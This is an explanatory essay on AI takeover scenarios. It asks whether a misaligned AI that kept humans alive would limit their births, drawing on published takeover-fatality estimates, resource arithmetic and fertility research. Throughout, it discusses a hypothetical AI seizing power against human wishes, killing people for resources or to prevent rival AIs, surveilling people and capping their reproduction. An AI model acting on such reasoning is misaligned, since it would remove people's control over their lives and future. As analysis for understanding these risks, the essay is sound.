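# Reproductive freedom and population caps for humans kept by a misaligned AI

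## What does it mean for a misaligned AI to keep humans alive?

Researchers have argued at length about whether anyone would survive if a misaligned AI seized power against human wishes. They have written very little about whether the AI would let survivors, who might be some or all of humanity, have as many children as they wanted. One essay, posted to the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2025 under the pseudonym A. Nobody, addresses this question directly and predicts strict limits. The rest of the evidence has to come from demography, conservation genetics, the record of governments that restricted births, and moral philosophy.

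A misaligned AI has goals that differ from what its makers and other people want. A takeover happens when such an AI, or a group of them, gains effectively all power against human wishes. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research uses a slightly narrower definition of takeover, which excludes AIs that some group of humans controls and AIs that gained power through deals they largely honoured. A keeper is a misaligned AI that holds power after a takeover and keeps some humans alive. These humans, its wards, might be eight billion people on an intact Earth or a few thousand in a shelter.

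An AI takeover and human extinction are different events. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a philosophical paper, says a takeover catastrophe can mean extinction, humanity's loss of control over its future, or a disenfranchisement that robs people of the capacity to lead flourishing lives. Humans kept alive by a misaligned AI have avoided extinction but have at least lost control over their future.

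### The dispute over survival

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives reasons why an AI indifferent to people might kill them. It could burn living things for energy to speed up a large project. Even if it left the biosphere alone, enclosing the sun to capture its light would freeze the Earth. It might also kill people to protect itself, because a species that has just built one superintelligence could build another, and killing that species looks easier than watching it forever. Soares answers the objection that people have not wiped out cows or horses by noting that horse numbers collapsed when cars arrived, and that the remaining horses exist because some people enjoy having them. He does not extend the comparison to reproduction, but the people who enjoy horses also decide how many foals to breed.

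Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of giving AI systems the goals that people intend), guessed in the comments that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing humanity. The largest part of that gain would come from avoiding delay, since keeping the Earth livable would slow the AI's industrial expansion by something nearer a month than a year. For scale, a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and human societies spend far more than that on preserving the environment or respecting gods they doubt exist. Because the gain is so small, a weak preference, one that an agent will give up only a tiny share of its resources to satisfy, could decide whether the AI kills humans or keeps them alive.

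Christiano put the chance of billions of deaths after a takeover at about 50%. He expected them to come mainly from wars between AI systems, from weaker AIs that kill people to win, and from odd preferences, such as wanting to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre.

In his reply, Soares did not dispute the estimate of what keeping humans alive would take. He said that his argument covered only a completely indifferent AI, and his post had already said that making an AI care even a tiny bit is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". He conceded that humanity might get a small future on an asteroid turned into a computer, in an alien zoo or, with luck, around a star. Another commenter in the same thread argued that an AI could protect itself by assigning several superintelligent guards to every living person, which would take few resources compared with the food and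 energy that the person needs anyway. If so, fear of a second superintelligence is a weaker reason to kill people, or to keep their numbers down, than Soares suggested.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky returned to the subject in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* they suppose, for the sake of argument, that an AI spends a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". That phrase could describe many outcomes. The AI might preserve people after editing them to its taste, much as conservationists might edit the cruellest parasites out of nature. It might hold humanity to the moral code of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or grant wishes until somebody wishes for the end of the world. They think even a terrarium of happy humans is unlikely, and in *So there’s at least a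 chance of AI keeping us alive?* they call the death of everyone "overwhelmingly more likely".

A limit on births would fit easily into their list of ways care can go wrong. Their argument matters even if Christiano is right about survival. His estimate of what it would take to keep humans alive shows how little motive an AI would need to do so, but it doesn't show what the AI would want for them. An AI that wanted humans to exist would have to do far less than one that wanted them to live as they choose.

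Some writers give the AI a selfish reason to keep people alive. In the model in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), a misaligned superintelligence chooses between trading with humans and stealing from them. Even when people have nowhere to flee, the AI takes only part of what they produce, because taking everything would destroy its own future income. If people can threaten to produce no more than they need to subsist, a patient AI ends up paying them in advance. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), AI lineages that depend on humans to restore them after failures benefit from treating humans well. But this dependence weakens as AIs learn to restore themselves, and a sufficiently autonomous AI population can keep growing while the human population shrinks. The degree of kindness that best serves the AIs' own reproduction may be too little to sustain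 a human population.

### How likely is a keeper?

Greenblatt tried to quantify the dispute in notes he calls low-effort and very speculative. If an AI takes over, he expects about 50% of the people then alive to die, and he puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%.

In his account, most of the danger comes from industrial expansion. An AI with no reason to protect people would kill them as a by-product, for instance by boiling the oceans. But he thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. They might care a little themselves, or others, such as aliens they meet later, might offer them something in return. He also counts acausal trade, a kind of bargain between parties who never communicate, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other would do. He puts the chance that a slight motive would not be enough at 20%. The AI might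 be too impatient to accept any delay, rival AIs might be competing too intensely for any of them to slow down, or the AIs might never get around to such a small priority. Together, these estimates give roughly a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.80) that a slight motive exists and is enough.

He then improves the odds a little, because the AIs might care a lot (he puts a 30% chance on a motive worth more than a thousandth of their resources) or might not want to expand quickly. That leaves a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. In expectation, expansion kills about 30% of people.

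An AI might also want to kill people, or do something to them that amounts to killing. Greenblatt gives this an 8% chance of causing mass death and a 4% chance of causing extinction. If expansion does not wipe everybody out, he expects the fighting during a takeover and its aftermath to kill 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. Including the risk from expansion, the chances of extinction add up to 24%, close to the 25% he reports. In the other 75% of cases about 35% of people die, which adds roughly 25 points and brings the expected share of people killed to 50%.

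This result depends on the 85% guess, which is shaky. One reader who replied to Greenblatt found the structure of the argument reasonable but could not put the chance that the AI would care about humans even a little above 10 to 15%. Using 15% instead of 85% in the same multiplication gives a 12% chance that a slight motive saves anyone. Nobody has evidence that would settle which estimate is closer to the truth.

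John Clark Levin, responding to Greenblatt's notes, is more pessimistic and expects about 89% of people to die if a takeover happens. He thinks the death toll would be near one extreme or the other, because people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, and the AI would either lose or exterminate them. Armies, hospitals and power grids protect a population well until they fail, and then the protection collapses all at once. Levin compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Counting futures with and without a takeover, he gives 63% to AI killing less than 1% of humanity, 8% to a toll between 1% and 99%, and 29% to either extinction or "a tiny fraction of humans kept alive in zoo-like conditions". The difference between those last two outcomes matters for reproductive freedom, though not for most other purposes,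 because an AI might hold a small captive population at a fixed size.

Greenblatt's definition of extinction raises a similar difficulty. He counts humanity as extinct if a takeover causes every human to be dead within 300 years. If the AI kept living people safe and comfortable but allowed no more births, the last of them would die well within 300 years, assuming ordinary lifespans. This would count as extinction even though the AI had killed no one. In earlier odds, in the comments under Soares's post, Greenblatt did not count it as killing if everyone lives out a normal life and civilisation then stops. Neither choice is a mistake, but a forecast of deaths cannot be used to predict whether the AI would allow births.

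His estimates of the resources needed to keep humans alive bear on births more directly than his odds do. He thinks preserving the Earth would take the most, though probably less than a billionth of the resources that AIs will ultimately reach. Keeping people physically alive in shelters while industry ruins the planet would take less, and keeping them only as uploads, digital emulations of their brains, would take the least, perhaps a trillionth. In each case he expects delay to account for most of the resources lost. Keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AIs by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Leaving the Earth intact would delay them longer, probably by less than a year but possibly by up to three. This delay happens once, at the start, and its length does not depend on how many children the survivors go on to have. His estimates therefore cover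 saving the people now alive, but not supporting their descendants.

### Births and population

Reproductive freedom is people's power to decide whether, when, with whom and how often to have children, and to raise them. Each of these parts can be restricted separately. A rule of one child per couple restricts how often people have children but leaves them free to choose with whom. If machines took every newborn to a nursery, they would end the freedom to raise children even if they set no limit on numbers. A cap, an enforced upper limit on the number of living humans, mainly restricts how often people have children, though a strict one can also determine whether a person has any.

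Demographers measure childbearing with the total fertility rate, the average number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. They calculate it by adding up the birth rates at each age. Suppose that in a given year, one in ten women of each age from 20 to 29 gives birth, one in twenty of each age from 30 to 39 does, and none at other ages do. The total fertility rate is ten times 0.1 plus ten times 0.05, or 1.5.

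Replacement fertility, the rate that keeps a population constant in the long run, is about 2.1 children per woman where few people die young. It exceeds two because slightly more boys than girls are born and some girls die before they can become mothers. If 100 women have 210 children, about 102 will be girls, and if two of those die young, 100 remain to replace their mothers.

A stationary population has a constant size, with births equal to deaths. Its yearly births equal its size divided by the average lifespan, so 10,000 people who live 80 years on average have 125 births and 125 deaths a year. A population cap can therefore let births continue at the same rate as deaths.

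### The claim to be tested

The worry is that an AI that keeps humans alive because of a weak preference would still limit their births. This worry rests on two premises.

The first is that a growing population needs more and more resources. Most freedoms take about the same amount of a keeper's resources per person each year, whereas children grow up and have children of their own. A population that grows by 1% a year doubles in about 70 years and is roughly a thousand times larger after 700, so steady growth will exceed any fixed allowance if it continues long enough. A. Nobody writes that every additional human needs food, energy, living space and healthcare, which take resources the AI could use for its own operations.

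The second premise is that a small, fixed population satisfies a weak wish that humans exist. The sceptical reader who answered Greenblatt gave a toy example of how this could work. In it, the AI loses one unit of value for each living person it kills, gains ten from a star handed over to humans, and gains a thousand from a star it uses for its own ends. Killing eight billion people would lose it as much value as giving up eight million stars, so it spares everyone and accepts the delay. But it has no reason to hand over a star, and it gives people only what they need to stay alive and perhaps happy. It also loses nothing by preventing a birth, and it keeps the star that the child's descendants would have needed.

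The first premise doesn't matter if the survivors choose to have fewer than 2.1 children per woman, because their numbers would then fall without any cap. The second is false if the AI cares, even slightly, that the people it keeps get what they want, since many of them will want children.

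## Why would births cost the AI more than other freedoms?

Most freedoms, such as speech, worship or travel, take up a roughly fixed amount of the AI's resources per person. Letting people have as many children as they want increases the population, and with it the resources needed for every other freedom.

A 2025 forum essay, *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, gives a reason to think the difference between births and other freedoms would matter more to a superintelligence than to a human government. It argues that in the long run, only the supply of matter, the speed of light and the accelerating expansion of the universe limit what such an AI can do. Within whatever resources it set aside for humans, the AI could run their world about as well as physics allows. Good medicine and free speech would then use almost none of the resources the AI wants for itself, but more people would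 need more matter and energy, which the AI can't create, however intelligent it is.

### How a population compounds

If b is the number of births per person per year and d the number of deaths, a population of N people changes by (b − d)N each year. Heinz von Foerster and colleagues began from this equation in *Doomsday* (1960). Writing r for the growth rate b − d and N₀ for the population at the start, the population after t years is

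N(t) = N₀·e^(rt)

where e is about 2.718. The doubling time is the t at which e^(rt) equals 2, which is ln 2 / r, or about 0.693 / r. That is 69 years at 1% growth and 35 years at 2%.

The formula is accurate only if r stays the same. The full title of von Foerster's paper gives doomsday as Friday, 13 November 2026. The paper's fitted curve had the population becoming infinite on that date because r rose as the population grew. Instead, the growth rate peaked at about 2% a year between 1965 and 1970 and then fell, as an essay in The New York Review of Books recounts. Whether people in an AI's care would keep multiplying is a separate question from how much of the AI's resources they would use if they did.

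If the AI made everyone ten times richer, and each person then used ten times as much energy, the energy it had to supply would rise tenfold once. Population growth of 1% a year would raise it tenfold about every 230 years for as long as the growth continued.

Consumption per person can compound too. If it grew by 1% a year while the population stayed constant, the cost would rise as fast as it would with 1% population growth and constant consumption per person. A keeper that cared only about cost would have to restrict the growth of both, or cap total consumption and let people divide it among themselves. Ending ageing would also matter, since population growth is births minus deaths. If people in a stationary population with 80-year lives stopped dying and went on having children at the same rate, their numbers would start growing by 1.25% a year.

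Uploads could multiply far faster than biological people, because a computer could copy a digital person in the time it takes to copy a file, whereas a child takes about two decades to become a parent. Keeping people only as uploads uses the fewest resources of the options that Greenblatt at Redwood Research considers, but it is also the option in which unrestricted reproduction could start using large amounts soonest.

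### How much energy would people use?

The figures in the table below are simple arithmetic and don't come from a published source. They start from 8.2 billion people who each use 10 kilowatts, which is close to the average American's use today across all fuels and electricity, and roughly four times the world average. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. For the reachable universe, the table uses the 4 billion galaxies given in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, which takes the number from a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. The table also assumes that each galaxy has 100 billion stars, each as bright as the Sun.

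| Years of growth at 1% | Number of people | Energy they would use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.2 billion | 2 parts in 10 trillion of the Sun's output |
| about 150 | 38 billion | a trillionth of the Sun's output |
| about 850 | 38 trillion | a billionth of the Sun's output |
| about 2,900 | 4 × 10²² | all of the Sun's output |
| about 7,700 | 1.5 × 10⁴³ | the output of every star in the reachable universe |

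Going from one star to all the stars takes less than twice as long as going from today's population to one star. Because growth is exponential, the assumptions about energy matter less than they seem to. If each person used only 100 watts, about what a human body burns, every later date in the table would be delayed by 460 years. Most stars are dimmer than the Sun, which would make the last date a few centuries earlier. The growth rate matters much more, because halving it doubles the time until each date.

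People who stayed on the Earth would reach a limit far sooner. The 38 trillion people in the third row would use more than twice as much energy as sunlight brings to the planet. After only 270 years, when there would be about 120 billion people, their waste heat would equal 1% of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, unless they got their energy from that sunlight. Food would impose a similar limit. In *How Many People Can Earth Hold?*, the population biologist Joel Cohen (1992) estimated that the world's plants produce about 225 billion tonnes of organic matter a year. That contains enough calories for around a trillion people, if they ate all of it, including the wood, and left none for other creatures. At 1% growth, 8.2 billion people would become a trillion in 480 years.

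The British physicist John Fremlin, whose calculation Time magazine reported in the 1960s, expected human ingenuity to solve the food problem and body heat to set the final limit on population. He put that limit at about 60 million billion people, which the growth rate of the time would have produced in under 1,000 years. An AI that left humans only the Earth would therefore have to deal with steady population growth within a few centuries, long before humans used a noticeable share of the Sun's energy.

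### Why growth has to end

The growth in the last row of the table is impossible. After 7,700 years, people would need the energy of 400 billion billion stars, but even at the speed of light they could have reached only those within 7,700 light-years. At the density of stars near the Sun, about 0.004 per cubic light-year, there are fewer than ten billion of those. This is an overestimate, because the Milky Way is a thin disc and much of a sphere that size would be nearly empty. The nearest large galaxy, Andromeda, is 2.5 million light-years away.

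After t years, people leaving the Earth can have spread through at most a sphere with a radius of t light-years, whose volume is (4/3)πt³. If the stars in it are evenly spaced, the energy supply grows no faster than t³. The yearly growth rate of t³ is 3/t, which is 1% in year 300, 0.1% in year 3,000 and 0.01% in year 30,000. The population keeps growing at 1% a year, so it must eventually catch up with the supply, however large the supply was to begin with. On the assumptions above, the population would need every star within reach after about 5,000 years.

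After that, the population could grow only as fast as the supply, which by then would be expanding by about 0.06% a year. Even this growth would end once people had settled everything they could reach, because the expansion of the universe carries the remaining galaxies away too fast for anyone to catch them. The same limits would apply to a humanity that kept control of its AI or never built one.

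Demographers have made the same argument with more colourful examples. Cohen describes a 1970 calculation by Ansley Coale of Princeton, who noticed that the population of the United States had grown by half in 30 years. At that rate it would reach a billion shortly before 2100, and one person per square foot of the country's land six or seven centuries later. Cohen says the population would outweigh the Earth after about 1,500 years. Growth of 50% every 30 years would actually take about 2,500 years from 1970 to reach that point, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. After a few thousand years, the population would form a ball of flesh whose surface, if relativity is ignored, would expand at the speed of light.

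The ball also illustrates the rule about the cube. If its volume grows by r each year, its radius grows by a third of r, so the surface reaches the speed of light when the radius is 3/r light-years. At 1% growth, that is 300 light-years. According to the Space.com article *Why We Must Flee the Planet*, a similar ball growing at 1.4% a year would reach the Moon in the year 4810 and Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, by 8825.

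Coale concluded that the growth rate must be very close to zero in the long run, and Cohen knew of no qualified scientist who disagreed. Growth can end through fewer births or more deaths. In *The History of the Human Population* (*Scientific American*, 1974), Coale wrote that the population stayed fairly stable until about 200 years ago because high death rates matched high birth rates, and that it grew when death rates fell. An AI that kept people healthy and safe would remove the high death rates that limited growth for most of human history, so growth could end only through fewer births.

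### Could people emigrate instead?

An AI with ships could offer to send its surplus humans to other stars, but the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1959) calculated that this would cost too much to replace limits on births. In *A migração interestelar e o problema da população*, the Portuguese version of an article on interstellar migration, he used an optimistic estimate that a nuclear-powered ship could reach Alpha Centauri in 350 years. He guessed the ship's weight per passenger from a nuclear submarine, which weighed 3,000 tons and carried 100 men. At 50 dollars a pound, each emigrant would cost 3 million dollars. The United States was adding 3 million people a year, so sending that many away would have cost about 9 trillion dollars a year, twenty times the national income.

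An AI with a mature space industry would not pay 1959 prices, but moving people would still take a great deal of energy. Accelerating one tonne of ship and supplies per passenger to a tenth of the speed of light takes 4.5 × 10¹⁷ joules, about as much as 18,000 people would use in 80 years at 10 kilowatts each. Sending a few settlers and letting them multiply at the other end would take far less energy. That would increase the total human population without relieving the Earth, where 1% growth would still add 82 million people a year.

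Hardin's other objections don't depend on money. During the 350-year voyage, births could only replace deaths, and somebody would have to strictly control marriages and most other social relations. A plan meant to spare people from limiting births would therefore strictly limit them for ten generations. Hardin also calculated that, with the world's population growing at 1.7% a year, the ships in transit would hold six times as many people as the Earth by the time the first one arrived. And the people willing to live under such rules would leave, while those who refused to limit their families would stay, and their descendants would fill the Earth again.

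The last objection holds only if children resemble their parents in how many children they want, which Hardin thought would happen through either biology or upbringing. The objection about life on board doesn't depend on this. Even a keeper that gave humans other stars might impose a temporary cap on everyone travelling to them, unless it sent them frozen or as data.

### Would a keeper care about a cost so far in the future?

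The argument so far shows that a population can't grow forever at a constant rate, but not that an AI would want to limit births soon after a takeover, or at a population close to today's.

At 1% annual growth, humans would need about 850 years to reach a billionth of the Sun's energy use, and by then the AI would probably own much more than the Sun. If it had been expanding at close to the speed of light, humans would need roughly 2,800 years to reach a billionth of the starlight in its territory. An AI willing to spend a billionth of everything it could ever reach on humans could give them four galaxies, enough to power about 10³⁴ people at 10 kilowatts each. A limit based on that budget would come thousands of years from now, at a population far larger than today's.

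A population that stayed at 8.2 billion would use only 2 parts in 10 trillion of one star's output for as long as the star lasted. The AI could let the population grow a thousandfold and then hold it there, and people would still use less than a billionth of that output. It would lose very little by waiting a few centuries to find out whether the population would actually grow.

If the AI would never reduce the population once it had grown, waiting to cap it would permanently increase the resources needed to support it. Each century of growth at 1% a year multiplies those resources by 2.7, so an AI that planned to freeze the population at some point would save resources by doing it early. How much this matters depends on how the AI values the distant future. Suppose it discounts future resource use by 2% a year, so that resources used a year from now count for 2% less than the same resources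 used today. Supporting a constant population forever would then be equivalent to 50 years of resource use at today's rate. Supporting a population that grew at 1% a year forever would be equivalent to 100 years, which is only twice as much.

If the discount rate is lower than the growth rate, the result reverses. Costs in the distant future then outweigh all earlier ones, and only physical limits on growth keep their sum finite.

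An AI that discounted the future by 2% a year would hardly care about the size of the population in a thousand years, but it would also be unlikely to keep humans. Delaying its expansion by a month would lose it about 0.17% of everything it hoped to gain, over a million times what it would give up for a preference worth a billionth of its resources. Greenblatt lists this sort of impatience among the reasons why a slight wish to keep people alive might not save them. To accept the delay for such a preference, an AI would need a discount rate of about one millionth of 1% a year, and it would then give almost full weight to losses thousands of years away.

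So the weakly motivated keepers, which seem most likely to economise on humans, would mostly be patient enough to consider the resources that births would eventually use. An impatient AI might still spare people if it cared about them enough to accept a delay, or if it had no plans to expand quickly and so lost nothing by sparing them.

### The freedom to build another AI

Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, stresses the danger of a second superintelligence, which suggests that people would lose the freedom to build AI before the freedom to have children. A rival AI could threaten the keeper's hold on power from the day of the takeover. No number of births could do that in the near future, and the burden of births would build up over centuries. A keeper that had decided to spare people would presumably already have some way to watch them.

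In the discussion below Soares's post, Christiano argued that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to well below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. If he is right, a ban on building superintelligence would be easy to enforce and would almost certainly come before any limit on births.

A ban on building advanced AI would interfere with few people's plans. Only a small part of humanity has ever tried to build it, whereas most adults become parents. Enforcing the ban could affect far more people, because a keeper might inspect every computer or assign AI guards to every person. It might also keep humanity, in Soares's words, "shackled forever to a low tech level", an outcome he considered improbable. That would change daily life for everyone, including their medicine and work. Most people would not notice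 a ban enforced only where the most powerful chips are made.

Fear of a rival also gives the AI little reason to limit births. A larger population would need more AI guards, but the number of guards per person would not have to rise, so the total resources needed to keep and guard people would grow only as fast as the population.

The AI would probably ban building another superintelligence before it limited births, but a limit on births would affect more people directly. It could stop a rival AI by controlling a few kinds of equipment, whereas to limit births it would have to influence what happens in nearly every family.

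### How much does one body displace?

Everything above measures the resources people use as a share of the AI's total, but the absolute amounts look very different. A reader who replied to Greenblatt's notes roughly estimated that an advanced computer could perform at least 10³⁵ operations per second per kilogram, some twenty orders of magnitude beyond today's chips. If a person weighs 80 kilograms and needs 100 times that mass in surroundings and equipment to live in minimal comfort, those 8,000 kilograms could instead perform about 10³⁹ operations per second. By the reader's estimate, keeping one person alive for a second would forgo as much computation as all existing computers could do in 3 billion years. The reader concluded that an AI would not keep people in biological form at all.

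If the objection works, it also applies to the people already alive, since eight billion bodies displace eight billion times as much computation as one. An AI that reasoned this way would keep no humans, or only uploads, so it wouldn't set a cap. But all 8.2 billion people, at 8,000 kilograms each, would account for only about 2 parts in 100 trillion of the mass of the solar system's planets. The disagreement is therefore about whether an AI would care about the share of resources people use or the absolute amount.

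Another reader argued that absolute amounts matter. Even if saving the Earth meant giving up only one galaxy in a billion, that galaxy would contain a hundred billion stars, and an AI that slightly liked having humans around might much prefer what it could do with the galaxy. The reader pointed out that someone who values peaches at five dollars and apples at five cents doesn't spend 1% of the grocery budget on apples. Greenblatt agreed that some preferences work like this, but he expected a different kind, in which an agent would devote a billionth of its resources to something even after learning that it was extremely rich. He also thought that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to keep humans.

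An AI that gives humans a fixed share of its resources would have more to spend on them as it expanded, so the share could support a growing population for thousands of years. An AI that will give up only a fixed amount for humans would not spend more when it acquired new galaxies, so steady population growth would use up that amount much sooner.

Greenblatt responded to the argument about displaced computation by imagining that humans kept control of the future and met aliens who wanted to go on living on their own planet. He asked whether people would really do something as bad as killing the aliens to turn the planet into computers. He found it plausible that an AI might respect the preferences of intelligent beings that already exist. Others in the thread doubted this, and one expected that even people who cared about the aliens would upload them anyway, because the freed matter could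 run far more minds.

Greenblatt's kind of respect protects living people, whom the AI would otherwise have to harm. It doesn't protect a child who hasn't been conceived, because that child has no preferences to respect. But the would-be parents do have preferences, and an AI that respects those can't treat a birth only as a poor use of another 8,000 kilograms of matter.

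## Would people in an AI's care have enough children to need a cap?

A cap affects people only if they would otherwise exceed it. Birth rates have fallen almost everywhere in the past half-century, and humanity may already be having too few children to replace itself. If this continued in an AI's care, a cap near today's population might never restrict people for long.

### Birth rates today

The United Nations' newest projections, in *World Population Prospects 2024*, give an 80% chance that the world's population will peak this century, up from around 30% a decade earlier. In the central projection, the population grows from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falls slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100. The global fertility rate fell from 3.3 births per woman in 1990 to 2.3 in 2024, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*, and more than half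 of all countries are below 2.1.

In *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026), Wood Mackenzie expected a new edition of the UN's population projections in July 2026, but in September the United Nations still listed the 2024 edition as current.

Recent birth counts suggest that the UN's figures are too high. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick published new estimates in August 2026, summarised in Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*. The UN's figures imply a fertility rate of 2.23 for 2026. After adjusting for the latest birth registrations, the economists get 2.19 at most. They put global replacement fertility at 2.20, not 2.1, because more children die young in some countries and the ratio of boys to girls varies. They concede that the 0.01 gap is within measurement error. The declines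 in individual countries are much larger than that error. In 2025 the rate was about 1.5 in Mexico, 1.35 in Iran, only just above 1 in Colombia, and 0.87 in Thailand.

A population can keep growing for decades after fertility falls below replacement, because the large generations born earlier are still having children. Demographers call this momentum. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect it to carry the population to about nine billion around 2056, before the population declines. The UN's low scenario, cited by Wood Mackenzie, is similar, with a peak of 8.9 billion in 2053 and a drop to 7.0 billion by 2100.

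The economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso argue in their book *After the Spike* (2025) that the world's population will keep shrinking after its peak, rather than level off, for as long as people average fewer than two children each. At 1.5 children per woman, each generation is 71% the size of the one before, and after ten generations, or about 300 years, a generation is 3% the size of the first.

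Whether a cap would limit births on these trends depends on its level. A cap of 10.3 billion would never do so in the UN's central projection. A cap at today's population would limit births immediately because the population is still growing, but in the low scenario it would stop doing so before 2100, and people could then have as many children as they wanted without ever reaching it.

### The argument from selection

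The decline might not last, mainly because people with large families leave more descendants, who may want large families too. Suppose that 1% of humanity, or 82 million people, has six children per woman, that all their descendants do the same, and that everybody else has 1.5. This group then multiplies by 6 ÷ 2.1, or about 2.9, each generation. The table shows the results, ignoring the overlap between generations.

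| Generations from now | Large families (billions) | Everyone else (billions) | Total (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 2.1 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 15.6 | 1.5 | 17.1 |

The total population falls by more than 40% in the first two generations, or about 60 years, which would look like the start of a permanent decline to an AI tracking only the total. After five generations, or about 150 years, the population is twice today's, and nine in ten people belong to the fast-growing group.

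Growth in this example depends on how many children keep to the large-family way of life. If 70% of each generation did, the group would double every generation and reach 2.6 billion after five. If fewer than 35% did, it would shrink. The usual real example is the Old Order Amish of North America, who have large families, keep most of their children in the group, and have doubled in number about every 20 years for decades.

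Genes could have a similar effect without any such community. The UN's projection method assumed that once a country has completed its transition to small families, its fertility drifts around a fixed long-term average. Jason Collins and Lionel Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, replaced that assumption with an equation breeders use to predict how a trait changes under selection.

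The equation compares two averages. If one woman has one child and another has three, the average woman has two children. But three of the four children grew up in a family of three, so the average child comes from a family of 2.5. Call the women's average f and the children's average θ. Heritability, written h², is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences between people. In each generation, fertility changes by

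h² × (θ − f)

so with a heritability of 0.3, the two women's children would go on to have 2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 2.15 children on average.

Collins and Page used a heritability of 0.3, the middle of the usual range of estimates, and assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of events. In that distribution θ is always f + 1, so fertility in their equation rises by 0.3 children per woman every 30 years, whatever the starting level. A country at 1.5 would be back at 2.1 in two generations.

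Their median projection puts world fertility at 2.21 children per woman at the end of this century, compared with 1.82 under the UN's method. World population reaches 12.4 billion in 2100 instead of 11.3 billion, with less than a 5% chance of stabilising before then. North American fertility reaches 2.67.

Seven years on, the projection looks too high, at least for its early decades. Global fertility had already fallen to 2.2 by 2025, about the level projected for the 2090s. An earlier paper, Collins and Richards's *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* (2012), did worse. It proposed that a recent rise in the fertility of developed countries was the start of a broad recovery to above replacement. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick instead find downward trends in 219 of 236 countries and territories, "not one leveling off", according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's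 *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). Selection takes generations, so a decade of falling births doesn't refute its effect on fertility, but it does show that other causes can outweigh selection for a long time.

The heritability estimate is also uncertain. In 1930 the statistician Ronald Fisher found that a woman could expect 0.21 more children for each extra child her mother had, and inferred a heritability of 40%. His data covered about 2,000 British aristocrats, and he assumed that mothers and daughters have similar numbers of children only because of their genes. *The Biodemography of Fertility*, a review of the field, finds this unlikely, since relatives also share an environment. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* cites a study of birth intervals that put the genetic share at about 15%. At that value, the recovery from 1.5 to 2.1 children per woman would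 take four generations instead of two.

### Why inheritance may not be enough

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues, including Spears and Geruso, responded to Collins and Page in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (2022). They objected that only the previous generation's fertility influences the next generation's in Collins and Page's equation, so fertility in developed countries can only rise, though it had mostly fallen over the previous half-century.

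Their own model has two types of women. The high type has F daughters on average, where F is more than 1, and a share p of those daughters become high types themselves. The rest become low types, who have fewer than one daughter each. If the daughters of low types always stay low, the high types shrink whenever

p × F < 1

and the whole population then shrinks with them. Mothers and daughters can therefore resemble each other closely, and large families can exist in every generation, while humanity dwindles.

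In their numerical example, high types have 1.2 daughters and low types 0.33. Of the high types' daughters, 80% become high types, as do 25% of the low types' daughters. The population shrinks by 1.3% per generation, but it would grow if 82% of the high types' daughters became high types instead of 80%. The example proves that inheritance doesn't guarantee growth, but it can't show whether real populations will grow or shrink.

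Their evidence that F itself is falling is more persuasive. They used survey data from 48 mostly developing countries, which have nearly 45% of the world's people and 60% of its births. In all but two of these countries, women born in the late 1980s had fewer children by age 30, on average, than women born in the early 1950s. In India they split women into 16 groups by region, religion, education, and town or country, and the number fell in every group. In the United States, religious women have more children than other women, but the average completed family size of both groups fell by about 20% between the cohorts born in the 1940s and the 1970s. The share of Americans who call themselves religious also fell, from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019, so some children of religious families are joining the low type.

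In most of the developed world, the number of children people have is also only modestly related to the number their parents had. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* finds that each additional sibling goes with about 4% more children. At that rate, someone with five siblings would have about a fifth more children than an only child.

These averages don't show whether any group, however small, keeps p × F above 1 for centuries, which is what matters most to the selection argument. Arenberg and colleagues accept that such a group may yet arise. The Amish have kept it above 1 for several generations, though in a country where others provide them with markets, land and peace. In a comment on the blog Overcoming Bias, one of the 2018 paper's two authors agreed that whether fertility would rebound above replacement was a fair question,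 and called for more research on the interplay with culture.

*Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) models one way culture could keep fertility low. Births fall when people adopt a new way of life that involves having few children. People who still want large families then make up more and more of each generation, until births recover. Fertility stays low only if new ways of life like this keep appearing. That might be easy after a takeover, since an AI could change how people live more often and more thoroughly than any industrial revolution. Collins and Page themselves mention virtual reality so attractive that it changes how much people meet each other.

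### What would a keeper's help change?

A keeper might provide so generously that the practical obstacles to having children disappeared. Parents would not need to earn a living, so a child would not harm their careers. Housing would be free, and machines could look after children at any hour. Whether people would then have many more children depends on why they have so few now.

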